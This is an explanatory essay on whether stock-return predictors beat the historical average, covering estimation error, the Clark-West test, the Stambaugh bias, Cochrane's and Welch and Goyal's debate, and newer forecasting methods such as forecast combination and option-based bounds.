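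An extreme teaching example from the Economics Network, a British organisation that supports economics lecturers, compares two forecasts. The first has a mean squared error of about 11 and the second has one of about 44,558, but only the second passes a statistical test for predicting direction. A trader who simply buys when a forecast points up and sells when it points down would prefer the second.

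For monthly stock returns, even a good forecast is only slightly better than chance at predicting direction, meaning whether the next return will be above or below average. If returns and forecasts are normally distributed, the correct forecast in the earlier table, which has an R² of 0.5 per cent, gets the direction right about 52.3 per cent of the time. The forecast $3x$ does so equally often, despite its R² of −1.5 per cent, and the noisy forecast does so about 51.3 per cent of the time. Direction is also an incomplete measure of value, because a strategy can be right in most months and still lose money if it is wrong in the months with the largest moves. Trading profits don't account for risk either, so Leitch and Tanner's result does not show how far accuracy diverges from an investor's utility.

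Cenesizoglu and Timmermann (2012), in *Do return prediction models add economic value?*, studied a large set of stock-return models in which both the mean and the volatility of returns change over time. They compared the models' out-of-sample forecasts with those of a model that assumes a constant premium, measuring both the mean squared error and the economic value of using the forecasts to choose a portfolio. Very often, a model had larger squared errors than the constant-premium model but still added economic value. More accurate models tended to be more valuable, but accuracy explained only a small part of the differences in value between models. Some of the value may have come from the models' volatility forecasts.

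More accurate forecasts can even come with worse performance when an investor chooses among many assets. In *Lost in Translation*, Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke (2024) controlled the accuracy of their forecasts by mixing in the return they were trying to predict. Each forecast was a weighted average of past returns over one to twenty years and the next month's actual return, whose weight they raised from zero to 10 per cent in small steps. When an investor used the forecasts to time the American stock market, her Sharpe ratio rose steadily with their accuracy. When she used them to choose an optimal mix of industry portfolios, her average return rose, but her Sharpe ratio improved only at first and then fell or fluctuated.

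Salcher and his co-authors blame extreme holdings. Suppose two industries both have a monthly standard deviation of 5 per cent and a correlation of 0.95, and an investor forecasts a premium of 0.7 per cent for one and 0.3 per cent for the other. If she has a risk aversion of 3 and no limits on her holdings, the mean-variance formula gives her a position of about 568 per cent of her savings in the first industry and a short position of about 499 per cent in the second. Because the two industries move together so closely, the formula treats the small difference in forecasts as an almost safe profit. If the true premiums are equal, these positions result from an error of 0.4 of a percentage point in the difference between her forecasts.

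## Can a genuine predictor lose to the average for decades?

A predictor with a positive true slope can still forecast returns less accurately than the historical average for decades. An investor has to estimate the slope, and the estimation error can make her forecasts worse than the average. Returns are also so noisy that the better forecast often loses by chance. Either effect can last for decades. An economist may only want to know whether the true slope is zero, but the investor needs to know which forecast will come closer to next month's return, given the data she has.

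### What it costs to estimate a slope

The rule of thumb from the opening section, that estimating a slope from $t$ months of data adds about $1/t$ of the variance of returns to the mean squared error, follows from a simple model in *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios*. Let the noise in returns have variance $\sigma^2$, and let the part of returns that the predictor truly explains have variance $\sigma_x^2$. The historical average misses the predictable part and has one coefficient to estimate. The regression captures the predictable part but has two:

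$$\text{MSE}_{\text{average}} \approx (\sigma^2+\sigma_x^2)\left(1+\frac{1}{t}\right) \qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{regression}} \approx \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{2}{t}\right)$$

When the true R² is small, subtracting one from the other and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives

$$\text{expected out-of-sample } R^2 \approx \text{true } R^2 - \frac{1}{t}$$

The regression breaks even when $t$ equals one divided by the true R². If the true monthly R² is 0.43 per cent, this takes 233 months, or about 19 years. Until then the historical average is the better forecast, even though it wrongly assumes that the expected premium never changes. Most predictors are probably weaker. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* estimates an average true monthly R² of 0.14 per cent from the in-sample results of 46 published predictors. At that R², the regression would take about 60 years to break even.

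The derivation assumes that the slope and the variance of the noise are constant, that surprises in the predictor are unrelated to surprises in returns, and that both forecasts use the same months of data. Campbell and Thompson deliberately break the last assumption. Their book-to-market regression had 20 years of data for its first forecast in 1946, while the historical average had 75. The regression's initial handicap was therefore 2/240 − 1/900, or 0.72 per cent, instead of 0.42 per cent.

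Estimation error does less damage to average profits than to accuracy. An investor who misestimates the slope makes bets that are too large or too small, but if the estimate is right on average, the expected profit is unaffected. Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, show that the errors do harm by making the strategy's returns more variable. This harm can be large when there are many coefficients. In their simulated commodity-futures strategy, an investor with ten years of data could expect to keep only 30 per cent of the in-sample Sharpe ratio.

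### Losing by bad luck

Suppose now that the investor knows the coefficients exactly. In some month the predictor moves the expected premium $x$ points away from its average, and the noise is $\varepsilon$. The average's squared error is $(x+\varepsilon)^2$ and the model's is $\varepsilon^2$, so the model gains

$$x^2 + 2x\varepsilon$$

The first term is never negative, but it is tiny. If returns have a standard deviation of 5 per cent a month and the true R² is 0.4 per cent, it averages 0.1. The second term averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 3.2. Over $n$ months, the model's expected total gain divided by the standard deviation of that gain is

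$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{n R^2}{1-R^2}}$$

Over 240 months, with an R² of 0.4 per cent, the true model's expected advantage over the average is 0.49 standard deviations. A normally distributed variable falls further than that below its mean about 31 per cent of the time, so the true model has about a 31 per cent chance of losing to the average over 20 years.

| True monthly R² (per cent) | Years of data needed to break even | Chance of losing over 20 years (per cent) | Over 40 years | Over 80 years |
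|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 60 | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| 0.4 | 21 | 31 | 24 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 22 | 14 | 6 |

The table gives the chances of losing for an investor who has nothing to estimate. With an R² of 0.4 per cent, it would take about 225 years for that chance to fall to 5 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the noise is independent from month to month with a constant variance, that the total gain is roughly normal, and that the predictor varies as much as usual over the period. A slow-moving predictor may hardly change for 20 years. The model's expected gain is then small, and the chance of losing is closer to one half. Estimating the slope also raises the chance of losing, from 31 to about 46 per cent if the investor estimates it once from the previous 20 years and uses it for the next 20.

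Campbell and Thompson concluded from a simulation in their 2005 draft that a real predictor can easily forecast badly for many years, even if its slope never changes.

*Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* reports a larger simulation, with 46 artificial predictors that start and end on the same dates as the 46 real ones. All the artificial ones predict returns, with slopes that never change. In the typical run their out-of-sample R² averages −0.22 per cent, or −0.10 per cent with Campbell and Thompson's rule against negative forecasts. With five times as much data, the average becomes positive. Genuine predictors could therefore produce results as poor as those of the 46 real ones, but the simulation doesn't show that the real ones predict returns. The simulated predictors have an average t-statistic (the estimated slope divided by its standard error, ignoring the sign) of 1.34. The real ones average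 1.06, about halfway between the simulated predictors and useless ones, which would average about 0.8.

### A test that allows for estimation error

A useless predictor has a true R² of zero, so by the same formula its expected out-of-sample R² is −1/t. If forecasts begin after 20 years of data and continue for 60 years, that comes to about −0.19 per cent. A predictor that scores −0.05 per cent has therefore done better than expected of a useless one, and a test of predictability has to allow for this negative expected score.

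Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, proposed a correction. (Two models are nested when one is a special case of the other, as the average is a regression with a slope of zero.) As before, $r_t$ is the return, $\bar r_t$ the average's forecast and $\hat r_t$ the regression's. The test works like this:

1. Calculate both forecasts' squared errors for each month.
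2. Subtract the squared gap between the two forecasts, $(\bar r_t-\hat r_t)^2$, from the regression's squared error. If the predictor is useless, the gap is pure estimation noise, and its average square is how much worse the regression should do.
3. Subtract this adjusted error from the average's squared error:

$$f_t = (r_t-\bar r_t)^2 - \left[(r_t-\hat r_t)^2 - (\bar r_t-\hat r_t)^2\right]$$

4. Take the mean of $f_t$ over all months and divide it by its standard error. If the result is above 1.645, reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5 per cent level. The test is one-sided because only a positive value is evidence for the predictor.

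The expression for $f_t$ simplifies to $2(r_t-\bar r_t)(\hat r_t-\bar r_t)$, which is positive when the regression forecast and the actual return are on the same side of the historical average. A month counts more when the forecast is further from the average, but there is no penalty for a forecast that goes too far.

Suppose that over 600 months the average has a mean squared error of 20.00 and the regression has one of 20.05, so the out-of-sample R² is −0.25 per cent. The squared gap between the two forecasts averages 0.50. Subtracting this from the regression's error gives an adjusted error of 19.55, which is 0.45 lower than the average's. The standard error is about 0.26, so the test statistic is 1.74. The test rejects "no predictability" even though the regression had the larger unadjusted error. The regression's forecasts contain a real signal, but they deviate from the average about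 twice as much as they should, like some of the inaccurate but profitable forecasts in the previous section.

The older Diebold-Mariano test, published by Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano in 1995, uses the squared errors without this adjustment. It divides the mean difference between them by its standard error, and researchers usually compare the result with a normal distribution. In the example the difference has the wrong sign, so the test finds no evidence for the regression. Inoue and Kilian note in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (2002) that Diebold and Mariano designed the test for models with known parameters. If the true slope is zero, the regression and the average become the same forecast as the data accumulate. The difference in their errors and its variance then both shrink to zero, and the normal distribution no longer applies. In samples of ordinary length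 the difference also tends to be negative, so the test detects real predictors too rarely.

The raw comparison is still the relevant one for an investor who wants to know whether the regression, estimation error included, would have served her better. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, tried to test both whether a variable has predictive content and whether the data allow it to be estimated precisely enough to improve forecasts. A significant Clark-West statistic supports only the first. A paper that reports one alongside a negative R² has evidence of a signal but hasn't shown that an investor could have used the forecasts as they stood.

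### Should economists use out-of-sample tests at all?

Inoue and Kilian argued that an in-sample test, which runs the regression on all the data, is usually better than a walk-forward test for finding out whether a slope is zero. A walk-forward test uses the early years for its first estimates and can't score them, so it has less information and lower statistical power. They compared the two approaches mathematically for very large samples, with forecasts starting after 30 to 70 per cent of the data. The in-sample test was more likely to detect each slope they considered. Its advantage was larger when theory specified the slope's sign, because the usual out-of-sample tests can't use that information.

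Inoue and Kilian also rejected the common belief that out-of-sample tests protect against data mining, which is trying many predictors and reporting the best. The researcher already has the returns from the evaluation period, so if one predictor fails the walk-forward test, she can try another, just as she could with in-sample tests. They proposed requiring stronger evidence from either kind of test when researchers have tried several predictors. Even with this correction, the in-sample test with a specified sign had more power, though some of their other comparisons became ambiguous.

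Another weakness of out-of-sample tests is that researchers must choose when the forecasts begin, which in-sample tests don't require. Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, found extreme variation in the results for 21 predictors depending on that date.

Inoue and Kilian's results are weaker support for predictability than they may seem. Suppose a variable predicted returns until 1975 and never since. With enough data, the in-sample test will still detect a non-zero slope, and Inoue and Kilian count this as a success because the variable did predict returns for part of the sample. But an investor who relied on the variable in 2005 would be making a costly mistake. Inoue and Kilian do not object to out-of-sample tests in general, and think such tests could help show what a forecaster could have exploited in real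 time.

### Slow predictors and inflated slopes

In-sample tests can also mislead, because they tend to overestimate the slopes on persistent (slow-moving) predictors such as the dividend-price ratio. In a short sample, a persistent series seems to return to its mean faster than it really does, because the researcher calculates the mean from the same few swings. High values of the ratio therefore seem to predict that it will fall. Since the ratio usually falls because prices have risen, high values also seem to predict high returns, even if returns are unpredictable.

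An approximate formula for this bias, which Robert Stambaugh made well known, is

$$\text{bias in the slope} \approx -\frac{\text{Cov}(u,v)}{\text{Var}(v)}\cdot\frac{1+3\phi}{n}$$

Here $u$ is the surprise in returns, $v$ is the surprise in the predictor, $\phi$ is the predictor's correlation with its own previous value, and $n$ is the number of observations. Using annual data for 1927 to 2004, Cochrane (2007), in *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, estimates that $\phi$ is 0.94 for the logarithm of the dividend-price ratio and that the correlation between the two surprises is −0.70. With his figures, the bias is about 0.04 over the 78 years, compared with an estimated slope of 0.10. After 20 years, the bias is roughly 0.17. If the true slope were 0.10, an investor's estimate would then average about 0.27, and her forecasts would swing far too much.

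The bias makes in-sample evidence look stronger than it is. In monthly data for 1952 to 1996, a conventional test gave a 2 per cent chance of seeing a result as strong as the dividend-price ratio's if returns were unpredictable. According to Cochrane, Stambaugh's correction raised that chance to 15 per cent. Campbell and Thompson note that the bias affects interest rates much less, because surprises in interest rates are not strongly related to stock returns.

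### The dividends that did not respond

Cochrane accepted that the evidence from returns alone was weak, but argued that economists had been ignoring stronger evidence from dividends. The dividend-price ratio rises and falls without drifting off for ever. When it is unusually high it must eventually come down, and it can do so only if dividends grow more slowly than usual or prices grow faster. If returns are unpredictable, a high ratio therefore has to predict slow dividend growth. For small changes in logarithms, the relation between the slopes is

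$$b_r = 1 - \rho\phi + b_d$$

where $b_r$ is the slope for returns, $b_d$ is the slope for dividend growth, and $\rho$ is a constant of about 0.96. With $\phi$ at 0.94, $1-\rho\phi$ is about 0.09. If $b_r$ is zero, $b_d$ must be about −0.09, so a ratio 10 per cent above normal should come before a year in which dividend growth is about 0.9 percentage points lower. In the data $b_r$ is about 0.10 and $b_d$ is about 0.01, which is close to zero and has the wrong sign. The title of Cochrane's article comes from the Sherlock Holmes story in which the important clue is that a dog did not bark.

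Cochrane then simulated histories in which returns were unpredictable and dividend growth was predictable, as the equation requires. About 20 per cent of them produced a return slope at least as large as the real one, but only 1 to 2 per cent produced dividend growth that looked as unpredictable as it does in the real data. The second percentage depends on the ratio's persistence, $\phi$. If $\phi$ is 0.99 instead of 0.94, the percentage for returns after inflation rises from 1.8 to 7.3, which is no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

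Erik Hjalmarsson and Tamás Kiss argued in 2021 that dividend growth adds nothing to a good test on returns, and criticised Cochrane for building his null hypothesis from values estimated in the sample. Cochrane denied advocating that method in his reply, *The Dog and the Straw Man* (2021).

To see whether Welch and Goyal's results contradicted him, Cochrane simulated histories in which dividend growth is unpredictable and all movements in the dividend-price ratio come from changes in expected returns. In each history, he started a regression with 20 years of data and then used it to forecast returns year by year. The regression beat the historical average in only about 20 per cent of the histories. In 30 to 40 per cent of the histories, it did even worse than the regression on actual data had. We should therefore expect poor out-of-sample results even if returns are as predictable as Cochrane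 believed.

These results are worse than the simple formula for estimation error predicts. The true annual R² in this simulation is about 4.4 per cent, and estimating the slope should reduce it by an average of about 2.4 percentage points over the forecasting period, so the regression should on average forecast better than the historical mean. The formula fails because it assumes that surprises in the predictor are unrelated to surprises in returns. With a persistent valuation ratio, the estimated slopes are too high as well as noisy, especially in the early years, and this bias probably explains much of the gap between the formula and the results.

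Cochrane thought his view and Welch and Goyal's could both be right. He agreed that regressions on the dividend yield were unlikely to help an investor time the market in practice, and disputed only the claim that their poor record showed expected returns were constant. On this reading, they disagree mostly about what the test measures.

### Welch and Goyal's reply

Welch and Goyal did not accept that low power explained their results. They compared an out-of-sample test to the other checks that economists run on a regression. Any check that can reject a model must sometimes reject a correct one, so running it loses power compared with running no check. An economist who is certain that the slope is stable doesn't need an out-of-sample test. But economists usually aren't certain, and a walk-forward test can detect a relation that has changed.

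Welch and Goyal also thought their critics had measured power in the wrong way. They argued that nobody should propose a predictor that isn't significant in-sample, so power should be measured only in histories where the predictor is significant. In simulations with a stable slope, their out-of-sample test detected the book-to-market ratio in 42 per cent of all histories, but in 67 per cent of those in which the ratio was also significant in-sample. For the equity share of new issues, the figures were 72 and 85 per cent. These percentages are probably too high, because Welch and Goyal set the true slope in each simulation equal to their estimate from the real data. Researchers publish predictors with large estimated slopes, and some of those estimates are large by luck or because of the bias in persistent predictors.

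Welch and Goyal's argument about timing is harder to answer. A stable predictor should do better as data accumulate, but the ones they tested did worse. The bias in persistent predictors can't explain this either, because it also shrinks with more data. Welch and Goyal point out that a test giving more weight to later forecasts would have more power if the slope were stable, and that their models would do even worse on it. Cochrane's simulations don't settle the matter, because he compared only the total score and not when the losses occurred.

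Changing slopes would explain the pattern. Suppose a predictor has a true monthly R² of 0.4 per cent for 30 years and then stops working, but an investor keeps estimating the slope from all past data. Immediately after the change, using the old slope makes her forecasts about 0.4 per cent less accurate than the historical average. Thirty years later, her estimate has fallen by half and the shortfall is down to 0.1 per cent. Once ordinary estimation error is included, her expected out-of-sample R² over the 30 years after the change is about −0.4 per cent. It would have been about 0.2 per cent if the predictor had kept working.

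Bad luck can also produce this pattern, because it is as likely late in the sample as early. Over 30 years, chance moves the score of such a predictor by around 0.7 percentage points in either direction (one standard deviation). This is larger than the gap between a predictor that works and one that doesn't, so the last 30 years of one predictor's record can't reliably separate the two. The in-sample regressions also failed in those years, which rules out ignorance of the coefficients as the cause, but not bad luck. The case against the predictors is stronger because so many of them failed, but the failures were not independent, since many of the predictors have stock prices in the denominator and all of them had to forecast the same returns.

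*Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* has some evidence that the slopes did change. Its market-neutral portfolios bet on each of the 46 predictors without estimating how large its effect is. In simulations this method detects weak predictors much more often than the out-of-sample R² does. With real data the portfolios earned a highly significant average of 0.16 per cent a month beyond what their exposure to the market would explain. These excess returns were at least as high before the original researchers' sample period as during it, so data mining is an unlikely explanation. After publication the excess returns were close to zero. Investors may have traded on the published predictors until the pattern disappeared, in which case a predictor could have been genuine when researchers found it but no longer useful after they published it.

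## Have later predictors and methods beaten the average?

Welch and Goyal advised economists not to judge a new predictor until they could test it on returns from after its discovery. By the end of 2021, there were 16 more years of returns and many new predictors. Goyal and colleagues tested 29 of the new predictors, from 26 papers, along with the 17 variables from the earlier work. More than a third of the 29 were no longer significant in-sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly out-of-sample, which leaves about nine at best.

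Even this test was lenient, because the data included the years that the original researchers had used to identify each variable. Goyal and colleagues were harsher in a working-paper version, where they wrote that most of the variables had no support even in-sample. Both versions use data to 2021, so the count probably depends a good deal on how one tests for significance.

### The survivors

Welch and colleagues published results for every variable in a version with data to 2020. In these results, nine of the 29 new variables are significant in-sample at the 10 per cent level, and only three of those nine also beat the historical average. The table shows these three variables, the equity share of new issues, and two older variables that pass both tests. R² is in per cent. The slopes come from the first and second halves of each variable's record and are comparable only within a row. Most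 annual predictors appear twice, apparently once for returns from July to June and once for calendar years.

| Predictor | Returns | Slope, first half | Slope, second half | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accruals | July–June | 4.70 | 7.16 | 12.82 | 16.68 |
| Accruals | Calendar year | 2.69 | 8.54 | 9.61 | 12.49 |
| Fourth-quarter consumption growth | July–June | −3.46 | −4.78 | 6.37 | 6.85 |
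| Fourth-quarter consumption growth | Calendar year | −6.02 | −4.48 | 11.91 | 4.86 |
| Cash flow | July–June | −4.67 | −2.22 | 4.86 | −7.34 |
| Cash flow | Calendar year | −6.15 | −4.58 | 10.53 | 5.16 |
| Investment-capital ratio | Quarterly | −2.17 | −0.93 | 3.90 | 2.26 |
| Bill rate | Monthly | −0.50 | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Equity share | July–June | −8.05 | 2.03 | 3.70 | −15.68 |
| Equity share | Calendar year | −8.10 | −0.15 | 7.96 | −0.32 |

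Accruals, the part of companies' reported earnings that they haven't received in cash, have the best record. With constant variance and a risk aversion of 3, their R² would be worth between 2 and 3 per cent of an investor's savings a year. The same calculation gives about 1.5 per cent for the investment-capital ratio, 1 per cent for consumption growth and 0.3 per cent for the bill rate. These rough conversions ignore trading costs and limits on holdings.

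The R² for accruals is 16.68 per cent, nearly the same as the 16.78 per cent that the consumption-wealth variable achieved with the help of later data. Both look suspiciously profitable by Campbell and Thompson's arithmetic. The accruals result has no obvious problem with later data, but accruals did best out of 46 variables, and the top result among that many usually reflects luck as well as predictive power.

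Møller and Rangvid proposed the consumption variable in *Fourth Quarter Economic Growth and Time Varying Expected Returns*. They found that economic growth in the fourth quarter predicted returns, while growth in the other quarters did not. They argue that growth and consumer confidence move together only in the fourth quarter, so weak growth then comes with low confidence, and presumably with investors who want a higher return to hold stocks. They also reported that the choice of economic variable made little difference, but that no longer seems to be true. When Welch and colleagues used industrial production instead of consumption, the fourth-quarter variable had no significant in-sample fit and predicted returns less accurately than the historical average in both annual tests.

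In 2008, the equity share was the only one of Welch and Goyal's sixteen annual predictors to pass both tests. It now fails the out-of-sample test, and its slope in the second half of the record is close to zero or has the wrong sign.

None of the new monthly predictors passes both the in-sample and out-of-sample tests. An index that Kelly and Pruitt built from many valuation ratios has an in-sample R² of 3.79 per cent but an out-of-sample R² of −2.21 per cent. Short interest, which measures how many shares investors have borrowed and sold in the hope that prices will fall, has the highest monthly out-of-sample R², at 0.74 per cent. But it isn't significant in-sample, and it had almost no effect in the first half of its record.

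### Averaging many weak forecasts

A forecaster who can't find a better predictor can still try to reduce estimation error. Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010), in *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction*, recommended combining the forecasts from many regressions, each using one predictor, because nobody knows which model is right and the best one may change. The simplest combination is a plain average of the forecasts.

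This works much better than putting every predictor into one regression, which is how the kitchen sink got its R² of −139 per cent. Suppose there are $K$ predictors, unrelated to one another, each with the same true R² on its own. Averaging the $K$ forecasts divides every estimated slope by $K$. The combined forecast therefore responds too weakly to each predictor, but the variance of the estimation error from each slope falls by a factor of $K^2$. After $t$ months of data,

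$$\text{expected out-of-sample } R^2 \approx \left(2-\frac{1}{K}\right)\text{true } R^2 - \frac{1}{Kt}$$

If 15 uncorrelated predictors each have a true monthly R² of 0.14 per cent, the average that *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* estimated, then with 20 years of data a regression on one of them should have an out-of-sample R² of about −0.28 per cent. A regression on all 15 should have one of about −4.2 per cent, and the average of the 15 separate forecasts about 0.24 per cent. The true benefit of averaging is smaller because real predictors overlap, especially the valuation ratios. If all 15 were copies of one variable, the average would be no better than a single forecast.

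Averaging also guarantees that, for any set of forecasts, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors. If one model forecasts 2 per cent, another forecasts 8 and the return is 6, their squared errors are 16 and 4, with a mean of 10. The average forecast is 5, and its squared error is 1. The improvement is larger when the forecasts are further apart. But the guarantee is relative only to the average squared error of the individual forecasts. If that error is large enough, the combination can still do worse than the historical average.

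In American data from 1947 to 2005, Rapach and colleagues found that combined forecasts consistently beat the historical average by statistically and economically significant amounts. Combinations did less well in Germany. Thomadakis (2016), in *Do Combination Forecasts Outperform the Historical Average?*, tested nine predictors of German stock returns between 1973 and 2012. He combined the forecasts using the mean, the median, a mean without the highest and lowest forecasts, and weights based on past accuracy, but none of these consistently beat the historical average. The term spread on its own did, with an R² of about 0.64 per cent from 1985 to 2012. A simple mean of the nine forecasts gives the term spread only a ninth of the weight, so the weaker predictors can outweigh it.

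Giving better models more weight requires estimating the weights as well as the models. Feng, Huang and colleagues show in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) that equal weights are optimal whenever each forecast's errors have the same total covariance with the errors of the whole group. This condition nearly holds for monthly stock returns, because most of each model's error comes from the same unpredictable part of the return. The differences that would justify unequal weights are small and hard to measure.

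Feng and his co-authors used 13 predictors and data from 1996 to 2019. For one-month forecasts, using either equal or estimated weights could do worse than the historical average. Blending the two kinds of weights in proportions chosen from the data always beat it, with an R² of up to 5.41 per cent and gains of more than 2 per cent a year for a mean-variance investor. For forecasts one or two years ahead, methods that relied more on estimated weights did better.

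There is reason to doubt the 5.41 per cent, which is more than four times Campbell and Thompson's squared monthly Sharpe ratio. The blend was also usually close to equal weights at this horizon, so the small share given to the estimated weights must have changed the forecasts a lot. When Feng and colleagues extended the data to the end of 2024, the blend still won at one month, but the overall gains were smaller.

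### Adding up the parts of the return

Campbell and Thompson's valuation formula assumed that the ratio of prices to earnings would stay the same. Ferreira and Santa-Clara (2008), in *Forecasting Stock Market Returns*, relaxed that assumption. Their sum-of-the-parts method starts from an identity:

$$1+R = (1+G_M)(1+G_E)(1+DP)$$

where $R$ is the total return on stocks, $G_M$ is the growth rate of the price-earnings ratio, $G_E$ is the growth rate of earnings, and $DP$ is the dividend-price ratio at the end of the period. In logarithms the three parts simply add up. An investor who expects 3 per cent from dividends, 5 per cent from earnings growth and no change in the price-earnings ratio forecasts a return of about 8 per cent.

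The parts behave very differently, so Ferreira and Santa-Clara forecast each one separately:

1. The dividend-price ratio changes slowly, so they use its current value.
2. Earnings growth is nearly unpredictable, so they use its average over the past 20 years.
3. For the growth of the price-earnings ratio, they try two methods. One is an ordinary regression on a predictor such as the bill rate. The other estimates the price-earnings ratio that has usually gone with the current value of the predictor, and assumes that the actual ratio will move part of the way towards it.

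If the actual price-earnings ratio is 10 and the usual one is 12, for example, closing the gap would add about 20 per cent to the return. Such gaps take years to close, so a second regression estimates how much closes in one period.

Only the third part uses estimated slopes, and they shrink these toward zero. With $s$ years of data, they multiply the estimated slope by $s/(s+100)$, as if they had seen another hundred years in which the predictor had no effect. With 30 years of data, they keep only 23 per cent of the estimate. Most of the forecast therefore comes from the first two parts, which don't depend on an estimated slope.

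The data run from 1927 to 2007, with the first 20 years used only for estimation. The table gives out-of-sample R² in per cent, with the lowest and highest values across the predictors.

| Method | Monthly returns | Yearly returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regressions | −1.78 to 0.69 | −17.57 to 7.54 |
| Campbell and Thompson's formula | 0.54 | 3.24 |
| Sum of the parts | 0.68 to 1.55 | 4.65 to 16.72 |

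Even the worst version of Ferreira and Santa-Clara's method beat Campbell and Thompson's formula. An investor using their method would have gained up to 2.3 per cent a year more than one using the historical average, with a Sharpe ratio up to 77 per cent higher. These forecasts are for the total return, which includes what an investor could have earned on bills, but Ferreira and Santa-Clara report similar results for the equity premium.

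The top of the yearly range deserves less weight than the bottom. With only about 60 yearly forecasts, luck alone moves the score of a forecast with a true R² of 5 per cent by around 6 percentage points in either direction. The 16.72 per cent is also the best result from many versions, all of which use the same dividend and earnings forecasts. Still, the method has some outside support, because the few strategies that held up in the tests by Dichtl and colleagues were based on it.

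### A ceiling on the Sharpe ratio

A regression can also forecast an absurdly high premium. Pettenuzzo and colleagues required the Sharpe ratio, which is the forecast premium divided by the volatility expected at the time, to lie between zero and a fixed upper limit. If the yearly limit were 1, the highest permitted premium would rise from 15 to 30 per cent as expected volatility rose from 15 to 30 per cent.

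The bounds apply to every past date as well as to the forecast. If the bill rate reaches a new high at which the current intercept and slope would imply a negative premium, those coefficients are ruled out and the fitted line has to move, even if the new return matches the old line's forecast exactly. Each new value of the predictor can therefore narrow the range of possible coefficients, which reduces estimation error.

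The table gives the average out-of-sample R² across the predictors, in per cent.

| Horizon | No bounds | Floor only | Floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | −0.53 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Quarterly | −2.33 | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Annual | −5.27 | 3.10 | 4.11 |

The bounds help more at longer horizons, where there are fewer observations and estimation error is larger. In monthly data, the ceiling doesn't improve average accuracy, but it does seem to make the forecasts more valuable to investors. For an investor with a risk aversion of five, the floor was worth 40 to 50 basis points a year compared with the unrestricted regression, and the two bounds together were worth about twice that. The model with the ceiling also allows volatility to change over time, so part of the extra gain may come from better timing of risk.

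Those gains are measured against a bad regression, and the historical average is harder to beat. At the quarterly horizon, Pettenuzzo and his co-authors forecast returns from a few common components of all the predictors. An investor using these forecasts without bounds would have been 0.04 per cent a year worse off than with the historical average. With the floor she would have been 0.53 per cent a year better off, and with both bounds 0.95 per cent.

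### Forecasts from option prices

All these methods estimate the premium from past returns or past earnings. Option prices are another source of information. An option on a stock index is worth more when investors expect the index to move a lot, so option prices contain a forecast of the index's variance. Under some assumptions, that variance sets a lower bound on the premium.

For a mean-variance investor with a risk aversion of one, the best share of savings to hold in stocks is the equity premium divided by the variance of stock returns. She is therefore content to hold all her savings in stocks when the premium equals the variance. More cautious investors will want a higher premium, so the variance is a lower bound on the premium. Ian Martin derived a more general version of this bound in 2017 and argued that it is close to the premium. It can be calculated from option prices without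 estimating a slope or intercept. If options imply a volatility of 20 per cent a year, the bound is about 4 per cent. If volatility doubles in a crisis, the bound rises to about 16 per cent.

Martin's measure did badly in the test by Welch and colleagues, with an in-sample R² of 5.66 per cent, significant only at the 10 per cent level, and an out-of-sample R² of −2.90 per cent. But the test uses the measure in a predictive regression, with a slope and an intercept estimated from past returns. Martin's theory fixes the slope at one and the intercept at zero. The regression therefore brings back the estimation error that the bound was supposed to avoid, so the result counts against the regression more than against Martin's own forecast.

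In *Estimating the Stochastic Discount Factor from Option Prices*, Shiraya, Yamakami and Yamazaki try to estimate the premium itself. Suppose a stock index stands at 100 and will be at either 120 or 90 in a year, and that bills pay no interest. Option prices show what investors pay today for a dollar they will receive only if the index rises, and for one they will receive only if it falls. For the index to be worth 100, these prices must be about 33 and 67 cents. The second dollar may cost more because a fall is more likely, or because investors value money more when markets have fallen. The stochastic discount factor, which is the price of each dollar divided by the probability of receiving it, separates these two explanations. If it is 0.67 for a rise and 1.33 for a fall, each has a probability of one half, and the expected return on the index is 5 per cent.

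Shiraya and his co-authors estimate this factor from the prices of S&P 500 options and what the options later paid. They let it depend on the market's return divided by its volatility, since a 10 per cent fall is much rarer in a calm market than in a turbulent one. Their estimates of the premium forecast returns better than Martin's bounds do out of sample. The method uses no predictive regression, but its coefficients are estimated from past outcomes, so it is still subject to some estimation error.

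### Pockets of predictability

Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann argued that stock returns are predictable only in short "pockets" separated by long periods with no predictability. A regression that assumes a constant slope would average the pockets with the periods between them and find very little. An investor who could recognise a pocket would use the regression forecast during it and the historical average the rest of the time.

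Cakici and colleagues disputed how much an investor could gain from this, since even small trading costs left the strategy without significant excess returns.

Pockets are also hard to recognise in time. Suppose the true monthly R² rises to 4 per cent, ten times the value for a decent predictor, and an investor knows the slope exactly. Over a year, her forecasts still have only about a 64 per cent chance of beating the historical average, while forecasts with no predictive value have a chance of nearly half. A year of success is therefore weak evidence that she is in a pocket, and by the time she is sure, it may be over. Daily data hardly help if the predictor moves slowly, because the daily R² is smaller by roughly the same factor as the number of observations is larger.

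### Chance or trading?

Published predictors may have declined because they never worked, or because investors learned about them. If a signal predicts an unusually high premium, investors who trust it will buy stocks now, which raises prices and lowers future returns. This should happen mostly after publication. If the original finding was luck, the predictor should do badly on any data the researcher didn't use, including data from before the original sample.

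The slopes in the two halves of each record are some evidence that the published results were due to luck. A useless predictor's slope should change sign about half the time. Of the 18 new monthly predictors that Welch and colleagues tested, eight changed sign, six kept their sign but had a smaller slope in the second half, and four had a larger one. That is close to what useless predictors would produce, even though researchers had picked these variables because they seemed to work. The papers proposing them appeared between 2008 and 2019, so for most of them, part of the second half came before publication. Trading on the published result can't explain changes that happened before publication.

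The equity share is a clearer case. It forecast badly from 1976 to 2005, but most of that period came before Baker and Wurgler published it in 2000.

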